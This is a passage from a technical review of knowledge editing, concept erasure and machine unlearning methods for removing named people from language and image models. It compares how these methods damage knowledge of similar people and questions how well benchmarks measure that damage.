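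Penalizing excessive attention during editing lowered the failure rates from 70% to 51% and from 88% to 72%. It also slightly lowered the edits' success rate on reworded prompts, from 99.6% to 96.4%. On Llama 3 8B, an ordinary ROME edit raised failures on unrelated properties from 7% to 71%, so the problem isn't limited to older models.

The last kind of failure matters for some requests but not others. An operator who wants to erase everything about the judge also wants the unrelated properties gone, while a claimant who wants a model to forget only their insurance settlement does not. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) constrains the edit to preserve unrelated facts about the subject. For example, an edit that changes the president of the United States should preserve facts such as the country's capital and currency.

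The old fact may also remain in the weights after a successful edit. Wang and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues, who found that edits can succeed in layers where the model doesn't mainly store the fact. Such an edit seems to override the old answer.

### Thousands of edits in sequence

Erasure requests usually arrive one at a time, so an operator may have to edit a model that has already been edited. Short lists seem manageable with methods that account for earlier edits. In Liu and colleagues' BetaEdit tests, Llama 3 8B ranked the correct answer first for 22.3% of neighbouring facts before editing. After 300 edits, the six methods of this kind still scored between 19.0% and 21.6%.

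Longer sequences of edits do much more damage. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's published scores after 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. The table compares their scores with those from the BetaEdit tests, all for neighbouring facts in CounterFact.

| Method and model | What counts as correct | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
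|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | Old answer more probable than new | 89.5% | 69.0% | 49.5% | 52.9% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | Old answer more probable than new | 83.4% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 62.2% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | Old answer ranked first | 22% | – | 0% | 0% |
| BetaEdit, Llama 3 8B | Old answer ranked first | 22% | – | 15.1% | 10.2% |

The two measures can score the same damage very differently. A model that has stopped working will still prefer the old answer to the new one about half the time, so a score near 50% may mean that it has lost everything, while its score on the stricter measure falls to zero. The two groups also applied the edits differently, in batches of 100 in the first two rows and one at a time in the others. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't tell whether GPT-J's partial recovery at 10,000 edits was real.

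BetaEdit adds a penalty for disturbing the sampled facts and regularly updates the projection to cover earlier edits. With BetaEdit, Llama 3 still worked after 10,000 edits, but it had lost more than half of its correct answers about neighbours. Over the second 5,000 edits, its score on neighbours fell by a third. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 59.0 to 57.4, so an operator who monitored only general ability would have missed most of the loss.

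Scores based on probabilities can also hide damage to the text a model writes. Suresh and Hariharan found that edited models often produced incoherent text even when their scores for edits and neighbours matched the published ones. They could not tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this. AlphaEdit also failed almost completely on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers are built differently.

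*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the long-run damage to the way edits accumulate. The upper limit on the size of the weights rises in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, but only logarithmically if each edit includes a penalty for disturbing them. *EvoEdit* (2025) points out that this penalty grows with the number of past edits and makes new edits harder to fit.

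Their own method gives exactly the same weights as solving for all the edits together, and its limit doesn't rise. It stores a running total of kkᵀ over the edited keys and uses it to update the solution with each new edit. Adding a fifty-first person to the list therefore loses no more accuracy than including them from the start. The same algebra should also let an operator remove someone who withdraws a request. The equivalence is exact only if edits in one layer don't change the keys in the next.

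Even this method loses some information about neighbours. On Qwen3-8B, the share of successful edits fell from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000, and the score on neighbours fell from 11.3% to 8.8%. Solving for all the edits together avoids the damage from editing in sequence, but the keys still overlap.

Some of the most impressive results on long sequences of edits come from a much easier test. *KLOD* (2026) reports a locality score of about 60 after 150,000 edits, against roughly 30 and 10 for two rival methods. The score is based on zsRE, a question-answering dataset that pairs each edit with an unrelated question. Meng and colleagues had warned that such questions hardly detect damage, because edits mostly affect related subjects. In their tests, GPT-2 XL scored between 23% and 25% on zsRE's unrelated questions before editing and after every method they tried, including fine-tuning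 that ruined its answers about neighbouring subjects in CounterFact. Suresh and Hariharan found that Qwen2.5-3B's score on these questions rose from 37% to 46% after 2,000 edits. The edits contained no information about the unrelated facts, so the score must partly reflect something other than knowledge of them, such as the format of the answers.

### Edits that share a key

The clearest evidence that overlapping keys cause the damage comes from an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who changed where their method, BetaEdit, reads the key. BetaEdit normally reads it at the end of the subject's name, which differs from one edit to the next. When they read it at the end of the prompt instead, many edits had keys from the same common word, such as "is". After 300 edits to Llama 3, this change lowered the share of edits that succeeded from 96.8% to 54.7%. After 2,000 edits, the model no longer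 worked with keys read at the end of the prompt, while 95.6% of edits still succeeded with keys read at the name.

Several edits to one person cause the same problem. The judge's birthplace, career and education all use the judge's key, and W can return only one value for it. If an operator computes separate edits for the three facts, the least-squares solution averages their values, and the average may not produce any of the intended answers. The operator would have to find one value that changes all three answers.

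Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SetKE*, describe a similar conflict when one question has several correct answers. The Roman Empire was in both Europe and Asia, and an edit that changes "Europe" to "Africa" may overwrite "Asia" too. They compared 500 CounterFact facts that overlapped with others in the dataset, because they shared two of their three parts (subject, relation and answer), with 500 that didn't. Three editing methods generally did worse on the overlapping facts. Such overlap is common, since only 5.92% of the 10,000 CounterFact facts they examined were free of it. (Some editors avoid changing W at all and store exceptions in a separate lookup table.)

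## Removing lists of celebrities and artists from image generators

Researchers have used least-squares edits like MEMIT's to remove up to 100 real people at once from image generators. They also check how much the edits damage generated images of other celebrities, so these experiments come closer to testing whether a list of people can be targeted than most tests on language models do.

### How a prompt steers the picture

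A text-to-image diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each of 20 to 50 steps until a picture remains. A text encoder first turns each token of the prompt into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion v1.4, the 2022 model that most of these studies use. The embeddings affect the picture through *cross-attention* layers. In each layer, one matrix turns an embedding into a key, which determines where in the picture the token has an effect, and another turns it into a value, which determines what the token adds there. An operator can make the name "Bill Clinton" produce a generic man by changing only these matrices.

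Each matrix W multiplies the embeddings, so an operator can edit W by solving the same least-squares problem as MEMIT. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) uses the embeddings of the names to erase as the keys to edit, and sets their new values to the outputs that W gives for replacements such as "a person". It uses the embeddings of names to keep as the keys to preserve. The solution again takes one step, without images or training.

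Because it is a compromise, it can still affect the retained names. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect is larger when the embeddings of the retained names overlap with those of the erased names, as in language models.

### The test with 200 celebrities

The usual test comes from *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They chose 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion draws so well that an automatic face detector recognises them more than 99% of the time, and assigned 100 to be erased and 100 kept. Both groups are celebrities the model draws well, so no obvious shared meaning separates them.

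After an edit, researchers give the model prompts such as "a photo of" followed by a name, and count how often the detector identifies the right person. After a good edit, this rate is low for the erased people and high for the retained ones. Lu and colleagues tested lists of 1, 5, 10 and 100 people, and later studies also tested lists of 50.

Their own method, MACE, is only partly linear. The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so words near a name carry traces of it. In one example, the embedding of the marker that ends the prompt was enough to produce a puppy. MACE uses a least-squares edit to remove these traces from the surrounding words. It then trains a small add-on for each name by gradient descent, and a second least-squares calculation merges the add-ons. When Lu and colleagues used only the first edit on 100 people, the detector still recognised 67.8% of the erased people,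 compared with 4.3% for the full method. (The first edit deliberately leaves the name itself unchanged, so this doesn't show that linear edits in general fail.)

*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a purely linear edit. It adds AlphaEdit's projection to the least-squares problem so that the edit can't change the output for names in the retain set. Each linearly independent embedding in the retain set uses up one of the 768 dimensions, leaving fewer for the edit. SPEED therefore drops names from the retain set if the edit would disturb them less than average, and adds slightly varied copies of the others. It erases 100 people in 5 seconds, while MACE takes about half an hour.

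Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (OCE), multiply the matrix W by an orthogonal matrix P to get PW, instead of adding a correction to W. This preserves the lengths of W's columns and the angles between them. A single matrix decomposition gives the best P. OCE also treats the erased names as one subspace instead of matching each name to its own replacement. For 100 people, this lowered recognition of the erased people from 7.6% to 3.4% and raised recognition of the retained people from 91.4% to 94.4%.

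In *GRACE*, Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026) take a nonlinear approach, training small add-ons that become more active when the network's activations point in directions associated with an erased person. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentages of erased and retained people recognised, in that order.

| Tested by | Method | Retained people before editing | 10 erased | 50 erased | 100 erased |
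|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | UCE | 89.7 | 0.2 / 71.2 | 0.0 / 31.9 | 0.0 / 20.9 |
| Li and colleagues | MACE | 89.7 | 1.6 / 87.7 | 3.4 / 84.3 | 4.8 / 80.2 |
| Li and colleagues | SPEED | 89.7 | 1.8 / 89.1 | 3.5 / 88.5 | 5.9 / 85.5 |
| Sun and colleagues | UCE | 97.5 | 2.5 / 90.9 | 38.9 / 88.3 | 58.7 / 76.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | MACE | 97.5 | 1.9 / 96.7 | 3.8 / 93.2 | 8.0 / 91.6 |
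| Sun and colleagues | SPEED | 97.5 | 3.2 / 96.5 | 4.0 / 95.1 | 5.2 / 92.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | OCE | 97.5 | 0.6 / 96.9 | 2.7 / 95.9 | 3.4 / 94.4 |
| Gong and colleagues | GRACE | 90.1 | 1.5 / 88.7 | 3.3 / 83.0 | – |

Every method does more damage to pictures of retained people as the list of erased people grows. In tests by Li and colleagues, SPEED lowered recognition of retained people by 0.6 percentage points with 10 people erased, 1.2 with 50 and 4.1 with 100. OCE lowered it by 0.6, 1.6 and 3.1 points. Each rate comes from about 500 pictures, so chance alone can shift it by about a point. With 10 people erased, the best methods therefore do almost no measurable damage. Erasure also usually becomes less complete as the list grows.

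UCE failed in opposite ways in the two studies. In Li and colleagues' tests, it erased everyone on the list but also most of the people it was meant to keep, and the model's pictures no longer matched ordinary captions. In Sun and colleagues' tests, more than half of the 100 people it was meant to erase were still recognisable. The two groups probably balanced erasure and preservation differently.

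Results for other methods also vary between laboratories. After SPEED erased 50 people, 88.5% of the retained people were still recognisable in its developers' tests, compared with 81.2% in tests by Gong and colleagues. The unedited models had almost the same recognition rate in both sets of tests.

Lists of more than 100 names create further problems. Many methods train a separate add-on for each name, so storage grows in proportion to the list (*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, 2026). A linear edit avoids this growth, but with 768-dimensional embeddings it can set at most 768 outputs separately. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*, put the practical limit of earlier methods at a few hundred concepts and present a method for thousands. Deng et al. (2026), in *Forget Many, Forget Right*, report that a closed-form edit can remove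 up to five times as many concepts as the best earlier method before image quality becomes unacceptable.

### How damage spreads through a shared face

Erasing even one person can change pictures of others, because the model represents all faces partly in the same way. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, studied this with a method called CARE, which leaves the weights alone and edits the value vectors in cross-attention while the model is drawing. An earlier method, AdaVD, subtracts the part of each value vector that lies along the erased person's own vector, t. Upman and colleagues argue that t contains both what is particular to Bruce Lee and what is common to faces in general, so subtracting it also affects other people. CARE subtracts along a different direction,

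d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹t,

where the M rows of B are the value vectors of a few concepts to keep, usually six. The inverse shrinks any part of t that these vectors also use heavily. The constant γ controls how strongly it does so, and a very large γ gives AdaVD's direction again. Both methods apply the subtraction more strongly to value vectors that resemble t.

Upman and colleagues measured damage with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of pictures and is zero if they have the same distribution of visual features. The table compares pictures of two retained people before and after each edit.

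| Person erased | Retained person | FID with MACE | FID with AdaVD | FID with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Lee | Tom Cruise | 71.2 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Bruce Lee | Anne Hathaway | 75.1 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Marilyn Monroe | Tom Cruise | 73.1 | 9.3 | 4.5 |
| Marilyn Monroe | Anne Hathaway | 74.9 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Melania Trump | Tom Cruise | 71.1 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Melania Trump | Anne Hathaway | 73.5 | 6.5 | 6.9 |

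CARE reduced the damage in five of the six cases, which supports the idea that a shared component accounts for much of it. Resemblance to the erased person doesn't fully explain the damage. With AdaVD, erasing Marilyn Monroe changed pictures of Tom Cruise more than those of Anne Hathaway. The detector test can miss large changes to pictures of retained people, because they can still be recognisable afterwards. MACE barely lowers recognition of retained people when the list is short, yet its FIDs are high.

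Melania Trump was harder than Bruce Lee to separate from the retained people. Upman and colleagues measured erasure with the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt. CARE lowered this score from 30.8 to 18.4 for Bruce Lee, but only from 29.8 to 21.9 for Melania Trump.

Protecting similar people can also weaken the erasure. When Upman and colleagues filled B with concepts closely related to Bruce Lee, his score fell only to 22.9, compared with 17.2 for their usual set in the same experiment. Pictures of Tom Cruise also changed more. A related concept shares some of the target's distinctive characteristics, so CARE protects those instead of removing them. Protecting the judge's brother this way might make the judge harder to erase.

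### Removing 100 artists

Lu and colleagues built a similar test from 200 artists whose styles Stable Diffusion can imitate, with 100 to erase and 100 to keep. They had no detector for styles, so they used CLIP scores on prompts such as "Image in the style of" followed by a name. The unedited model scored 29.6 for the artists to erase and 28.9 for the artists to keep. After MACE, the scores were 22.6 and 28.6. UCE erased the listed styles slightly more thoroughly, at 21.3, but lowered the score for retained artists to 25.7. ESD-u, a fine-tuning method, scored about 19.6 for both groups, so it damaged the retained styles about as much as the erased ones.

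Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, did better by editing the text encoder. They trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations and identified the features that each listed name activates but no retained name does. Their method switches off these features only if a prompt appears to contain a listed name. With 100 artists erased, the listed artists scored 19.9 and the retained artists scored 29.0, the same as before the edit. With 50 celebrities erased, the detector recognised none of them and 89.1% of the retained people, the same percentage as with the unedited model.

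### Why the test may flatter the methods

Many of these experiments give the method the names of the retained people in advance. Tian and colleagues trained their autoencoder on all 200 celebrity names, and say the rival methods also used the retained celebrities as examples. An operator can list some people to protect, but not everyone the model knows.

An edit may protect mainly the names it uses as examples of what to keep. After MACE removed 100 artists, the retained artists scored almost as well as before, but recognition of celebrities fell from 89.1% to 10.8%. The edit had used the retained artists as examples, but presumably not the celebrities. The damage may have reached the celebrities because artists' names are also personal names. GRACE doesn't use a list of people to keep, and it lost 7.1 points on retained people with 50 erased, although differences in the method or the test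 could also explain this.

The retained celebrities are also not chosen for their similarity to the erased ones, though some happen to share a first name with one. Bill Clinton is on the list to erase and Bill Murray on the list to keep, and Lu and colleagues show that MACE can still draw Murray. They attribute this partly to training their add-ons mainly on the later drawing steps, because the early steps form a vague face that could belong to anyone called Bill. But one success is weak evidence about relatives or lookalikes, and an average over 100 people can hide severe damage to a few. OCE's loss of 3.1 points could come from slightly worse pictures of everyone or from the complete loss of three people.

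Tests find more damage when they check concepts similar to the erased one, though these tests mostly cover things other than people. *EMMA* (2025) compares similar concepts with randomly chosen ones. For objects, MACE's accuracy was 91.6% on random concepts and 79.4% on similar ones, while the unedited model did equally well on both. *Erasing More Than Intended* (2025) also reports marked damage to visually similar concepts. Damage can also spread to concepts that only share a word with the erased one. In *UnHype* (2026), which also uses the 200-celebrity test, a model edited to remove nudity partly suppressed nude-coloured lipstick and naked mole rats.

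Choosing only people whom the model draws almost perfectly probably makes the test easier still. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing one concept mainly affects related concepts, but that erasing any concept at all damaged "Bell Cote" (a small church belfry) and "Oboe", which the model had drawn correctly only about 60% of the time before editing. People whom a model draws less reliably may be similarly fragile, but the 99% threshold excludes them. Finding enough celebrities that a newer model draws well can also be hard. *Z-Erase* (2026) reports that Z-Image Turbo couldn't draw every celebrity faithfully, so its test has 50 names per group, including some comic characters. The paper also criticises earlier work for relying only on detectors, and adds human ratings.

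A model can also retain erased people's faces even when their recognition rate is low. Gong and colleagues searched for artificial embeddings that would bring back an erased celebrity, listed as "Ariana". The detector recognised her in 43.5% of the resulting pictures after MACE, 41.0% after SPEED and 36.0% after GRACE, compared with 89.5% for the unedited model. The edits had weakened the link between her name and her face, but the network could still draw her.

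## What happens to similar people when named people are unlearned

Projections, steering vectors and closed-form edits can all affect people who resemble the ones on a list. The cause could be the methods, which apply the same weighted sums to everyone, or the model, which represents similar people in similar ways. Gradient-based unlearning helps to tell these explanations apart because it isn't limited to linear operations. In most tests, it also damages the model's knowledge of similar people. If it didn't, the linear methods would be the likely cause of the damage.

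### How unlearning one person changes another

Ordinary training lowers the model's loss on each answer, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer. *Gradient ascent* instead changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. This loss has no upper limit, so the method has no built-in stopping point and can ruin the model if it runs for too long.

*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) slows down as the answer becomes less likely. It minimises (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability, and β is a constant. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 0.1, this factor falls from 1 at the start to 0.40 when the answer is a million times less likely than it was originally, and to 0.02 when it is 10^20 times less likely. Researchers often combine gradient ascent or NPO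 with ordinary training on a retain set.

Let g be the gradient of the loss on a question about the judge, and g′ the gradient for a question about the brother. A small step of gradient ascent changes the weights by ηg, where η is the step size, and so changes the brother's loss by about η(g·g′). Within a single weight matrix, the gradient for one token has the form dkᵀ. Here k is the vector that enters the matrix, which the previous sections called the key, and d measures how the loss responds to the matrix's output. The product of the two gradients is then

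g·g′ = (d·d′)(k·k′).

The second factor is the overlap between the two keys, which also determines how far a ROME edit spreads, although ROME whitens the keys first. A single gradient step therefore affects the brother in much the same way as a closed-form edit. Over many steps, gradient methods can also change the keys, so they could separate the two men if the training data included questions about both.

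Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, showed the same effect exactly in a simpler model, linear regression, where the prediction for an input x is x·θ and θ holds the weights. Gradient ascent on a deleted input changes θ only in the direction of that input. The prediction for any other input shifts in proportion to its dot product with the deleted one, and the extra squared error, compared with retraining, is proportional to the square of that dot product. If all inputs have length one, an input with a cosine of 0.8 to the deleted one has 16 times as much extra error as one with a cosine of 0.2.

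Dolgova and Stich found a similar pattern in a network that classifies handwritten digits. After they unlearned the digit 9, the digits closest to it in the network's representation lost the most accuracy compared with a retrained network.

Training on the retain set repairs only part of this damage. For a related method, which trains the model on random labels for the deleted examples, there is a proof that training on every retained example restores the correct predictions for those examples but not always for new ones nearby. The proof covers only a simple classifier with at least as many dimensions as examples. If the result carries over to language models, an operator could train on known questions about the brother and still leave the model's answers to new ones damaged.

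### Lists of invented authors

The most widely used test of unlearning for people is TOFU, which Maini and colleagues published in 2024. It has 200 authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget a specified list of 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the total).

*TULIP* (2026) describes how TOFU measures forgetting. For each question, researchers compute a *truth ratio*, which compares the probabilities the model gives to wrong answers with the probability it gives to a reworded correct answer. The *forget quality* is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of a model trained without the forgotten authors. A high value means the test found no clear difference between the two models.

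A passing score is easier to get with a short list. Two authors give only 40 questions, so the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the truth ratios can reach about 0.27 before the p-value falls below 0.1. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the limit is about 0.09.

Several recent methods do well on TOFU:

- *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares a method called UNLEARN with six others, including gradient ascent and NPO, on Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23. Only UNLEARN reached a forget quality above 0.1 on all three models while staying close to the original model's general performance.
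- *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a projection to keep forgetting from interfering with other knowledge. It reports higher forget quality than competing methods for lists of 2 and 10 authors.
- Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, present PINT, which had the best average trade-off between forgetting and general performance across eight tests. These covered personal information, hazardous knowledge, and copyrighted books and news as well as artificial noise planted in the training data.

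PINT reduces the statistical dependence between the model's last-layer activations and the next token in the forget set, and keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values. In one TOFU example, the original model correctly says that an author's father is a florist and mother is a game developer. After unlearning, it gives them other occupations, such as actor and literature professor. Shkabrii and colleagues warn that rankings of unlearning methods are unreliable when researchers compare one saved version of each model, since the rule for choosing that version can change which method looks best, so they compared whole curves of forgetting against general performance.

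TOFU averages its results over all the retained authors and doesn't separately score those who most resemble the forgotten ones, so a good score is weak evidence that the model still knows about these similar authors. When the model is made to forget two authors, it could also lose everything about two of the other 198, and its average score on retained authors would fall by only about 1%.

TOFU also makes forgetting easier than it would be for real people. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that models more easily forget people they learned about in a short extra round of training, as in TOFU, than people they learned about in their original training. The researcher also has the exact questions and answers that the model learned from, which an operator usually won't. NPO combined with retain-set training reached a forget quality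 of 0.53 for a single author with those questions, but only 0.09 with 20 questions that the model had generated about the author. General performance fell from 0.63 to 0.61 with the original questions and to 0.53 with the generated ones.

### Real people and their neighbours

RWKU, a benchmark by Jin and colleagues, uses 200 celebrities whom models learned about in their original training. It has separate questions about closely related subjects, or neighbours, so it measures some of the damage that is lost in TOFU's averages. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses RWKU to compare ways of producing the forget set. These include RWKU's own set, which GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia, and the paper's method, MAGE, which starts from a person's name and repeatedly prompts the model for information about them. The last column of the table is the neighbours' loss divided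 by the targets' loss.

| Method and source of forget set | Score on targets (0.678 before) | Score on neighbours (0.690 before) | Neighbours' loss relative to targets' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, RWKU | 0.596 | 0.638 | 63% |
| Gradient ascent, MAGE | 0.537 | 0.638 | 36% |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training, RWKU | 0.526 | 0.645 | 29% |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training, MAGE | 0.486 | 0.584 | 55% |
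| NPO, RWKU | 0.640 | 0.651 | 101% |
| NPO, MAGE | 0.330 | 0.404 | 82% |

NPO with MAGE caused the most forgetting, cutting the targets' score by about half and the neighbours' by about two fifths. None of the six combinations removed most of the knowledge about the targets, and all of them damaged knowledge about the neighbours. Retain-set training helped in some cases, but the neighbours still lost between 29% and 55% as much as the targets.

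General tests gave conflicting results for the same NPO model. Its score fell only from 0.424 to 0.412 on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, but from 0.406 to 0.166 on TriviaQA, which tests trivia. *PreUnlearn* (2026) measures damage separately for the forget set, related text and unrelated subjects instead of relying on one overall score.

In *OPT-OUT*, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) chose neighbours more systematically. They took 20 target people from Wikipedia's most popular pages. For each target, they chose the 10 people with the most page views among those whose pages and the target's page linked to each other, which gave 144 different neighbours in total. GPT-4o then turned the Wikipedia pages into 15,651 questions about the targets and 90,954 about the neighbours.

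The results are averages over five target people, unlearned one at a time. In the table, the retain score combines results on neighbours with results on general instructions. The last column gives the average score on eight standard benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Forget score | Retain score | Average on standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45.5 | 51.2 | 64.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 70.9 | 0.0 | 33.8 |
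| NPO | 89.7 | 0.0 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 77.1 | 45.7 | 61.5 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 82.6 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| Opt-Out | 87.8 | 46.6 | 63.3 |

The retain score is a harmonic mean, which is close to zero if any of its parts is, so a score of 0.0 doesn't prove that the model lost everything about the neighbours. But the benchmark averages also fell by more than 40%, which shows that gradient ascent and NPO badly damaged the whole model when used alone.

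Adding questions about the neighbours to training recovered most of the loss. Adding only general instructions protected the benchmark scores, and the model forgot the targets about as well, but the retain score was much lower. The model seems to need examples of the neighbours to tell them apart from the target. Opt-Out also penalises how far the distribution of the weights moves from its starting point, which improved forgetting without lowering the retain score any further.

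Even with this help, removing one person lowered the retain score by about 9%. The test questions were about the same neighbours as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to relatives left out of the training questions. It also doesn't show how much further the score would fall if the operator had to remove 50 people.

### Private data that nobody listed

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to unlisted people when unlearning does not also train the model to preserve information about similar people. They used about 500,000 emails from staff at the energy company Enron, which a US regulator had made public. They extracted pairs of a person and a private detail, such as an email address, and trained Llama 3.2 3B on the emails and news articles. They then had the model unlearn a share of the private details and measured what it still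 revealed about the rest.

Before unlearning, the model gave the right detail in response to 14.5% of direct questions. After gradient ascent on 20% of the details, it did so for 0.49% of the listed details and 0.43% of the unlisted ones. NPO lowered both figures to 0.49%. Even when only 5% of the details were listed, both figures fell below 1%. Gradient ascent barely changed the model's answers about news articles or its MMLU score, so someone relying on ordinary tests of general ability would have thought the unlearning was precise, even though it had suppressed almost every unlisted detail.

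Chen and colleagues count this spread as partly useful, because they assume that an operator wants to remove all private data but can find only some of it. If the goal is to remove only the people on a list, the spread is collateral damage to nearly everyone else. Chen and colleagues saw a similar result on TOFU, where they used gradient ascent to unlearn a fifth of 424 questions about fictional authors' birth dates and birthplaces. Correct answers fell from 42.5% to zero for both the unlearned questions and the rest.

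Forgetting may have spread to unlisted people partly because the questions were worded alike. Every Enron question asked for a named person's email address or a similar detail, in the same format. Gradient ascent might have taught the model to stop answering questions of that form, whoever they were about. The retain set contained only news, so nothing in the training discouraged this. Adding ordinary training on news to gradient ascent made little difference, leaving 0.24% of listed people's details and 0.43% of unlisted people's. Penalizing changes to the model's original predictions on news instead prevented most of the damage but also most of the forgetting.

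Much of the suppressed knowledge also remained in the weights. After Chen and colleagues briefly retrained the gradient-ascent model on 50 examples, it again produced about 54% of listed and 55% of unlisted details. The original model produced 61% after similar retraining, and a model never trained on the emails produced only 13%.

### What predicts who is affected

Some unlisted details became much less likely than others. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how far its log-probability fell, then compared this with three measures of how closely it was related to the listed details:

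- The dot product between its gradient and the average gradient of the listed details had a correlation of 0.73 with forgetting under gradient ascent, and 0.55 under NPO.
- The cosine similarity between its activations and those of the listed details had a correlation of at most 0.36, in the last hidden layer, and close to none in the first.
- Closeness in the network of who emailed whom had a correlation of −0.047, or practically none.

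In one case, an unlisted address with strong links to the listed people became more likely to appear after unlearning. Searching a listed person's contacts would therefore have found few of the unlisted people harmed by unlearning. Family ties or shared careers may be more informative, since people who exchange emails may have little in common in the text a model learns from.

The correlation for gradients is high partly because each small step of gradient ascent changes another item's loss roughly in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients, so this measure nearly predicts the effect of the first step. It is still useful because it continued to explain about half of the variation after many steps. An operator could compute it before changing any weights, but only for unlisted people they can name and write questions about.

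In other experiments, the representations mattered more. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that retained examples closer to the forget set in representation space lost more after unlearning. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the damage to entities that overlap very strongly with the unlearned ones. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and counted two entities as overlapping if their whitened similarity reached 0.9 in at least one layer. After unlearning one group of entities with gradient ascent or NPO, they asked the model what each overlapping entity was, what category it belonged to and what it was associated with. Another language model scored the answers 0, 0.5 or 1.

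Entities that overlapped with the unlearning targets, but were not targets themselves, lost an average of 0.331 points, while unrelated entities lost 0.082. When the researchers instead unlearned the same number of randomly chosen entities, the overlapping entities lost only 0.052. The 0.331 average covers 12 combinations of model, unlearning method and subject area, and the loss ranged from 0.145 to 0.569. Llama was more vulnerable than Qwen. In 8 of the 12 combinations, the overlapping entities lost more than the targets.

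At every strength of unlearning that Li, Zhu and colleagues tested, the overlapping entities were damaged about as much as the ones they meant to remove. As they increased the number of training passes from one to eight, the loss rose from 0.07 to 0.86 for the overlapping entities and from 0.03 to 0.80 for the removed ones.

The loss of 0.331 probably overstates the risk to a typical unlisted person, because the researchers selected pairs with extreme overlap. The random comparison used the same number of requests, but the researchers didn't check that it caused the same amount of forgetting. If the random entities were harder to unlearn, some of the gap between 0.331 and 0.052 would come from weaker unlearning. The scores also depend on a language model's judgment.

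The damaged entities were well-known subjects such as Nintendo and Australia, medical terms, and words for demographic groups; none were private people. After unlearning, Llama described Australia as a science fiction film. The overlap also depended heavily on context. In a sample of 30 pairs, the average similarity was 0.9996 when the model processed only the names, but 0.26 when the names appeared in questions, compared with 0.13 for unrelated pairs. Two people whose names alone produce nearly identical activations may therefore be much easier to tell apart in a full sentence.

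The two studies measured different things, which may explain why overlap had a strong effect in one but only a weak correlation of 0.36 in PrivUn. Chen and colleagues read the activations at the private detail, such as the characters of an email address, while Li, Zhu and colleagues read them at the name. PrivUn also averaged each item's similarity over all the listed items, which can hide one very close match. For example, an unlisted person with a similarity of 0.95 to one of 50 listed people and 0.1 to the other 49 would have an average similarity of only 0.12.

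PrivUn also used ordinary cosines, which Hu and colleagues' results suggest are a poor guide to interference. And its comparison favors gradients over activations, because its gradient measure includes the sizes of the gradients while its cosine ignores the lengths of the activations.

The formula for a single gradient step suggests how both results can hold. The damage depends on the overlap between the keys multiplied by the overlap between the changes the two answers require. When the keys are almost identical, as in the pairs that Li, Zhu and colleagues selected, the key overlap can be enough to cause severe damage. Across the Enron details, where the questions are all alike, differences in the overlap between the required changes may matter more. Gradient similarity includes both factors, so it should predict damage better. This explanation fits the evidence, but neither study tested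 it. Controlled experiments that vary entanglement directly would be a better test.

Overlap therefore explains damage under both kinds of method, so switching from a linear edit to gradient-based unlearning doesn't remove the problem. Gradient methods have an advantage when an operator can supply many examples of the neighbours to protect, as Choi and colleagues did. Closed-form edits can also protect named people, but neither approach protects people the operator didn't think of.

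### Lists that lean towards one group

Orsingher and colleagues tested their warning that unlearning a skewed list of people can change how a model answers questions about people it has never seen. Their benchmark, FAIRGET, has 4,000 invented people, 40,000 pictures and about 225,000 questions and answers. They used half of the people for training and unlearning. The other half never appear in training, so any pattern in the model's answers about them must come from general associations it has learned.

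The measure is the *demographic parity* gap. If the model guesses "right-wing" for 40% of the unfamiliar men in the pictures and 50% of the other people, the gap is 10 percentage points. The invented people have balanced traits, so a model trained on all of them should have a small gap.

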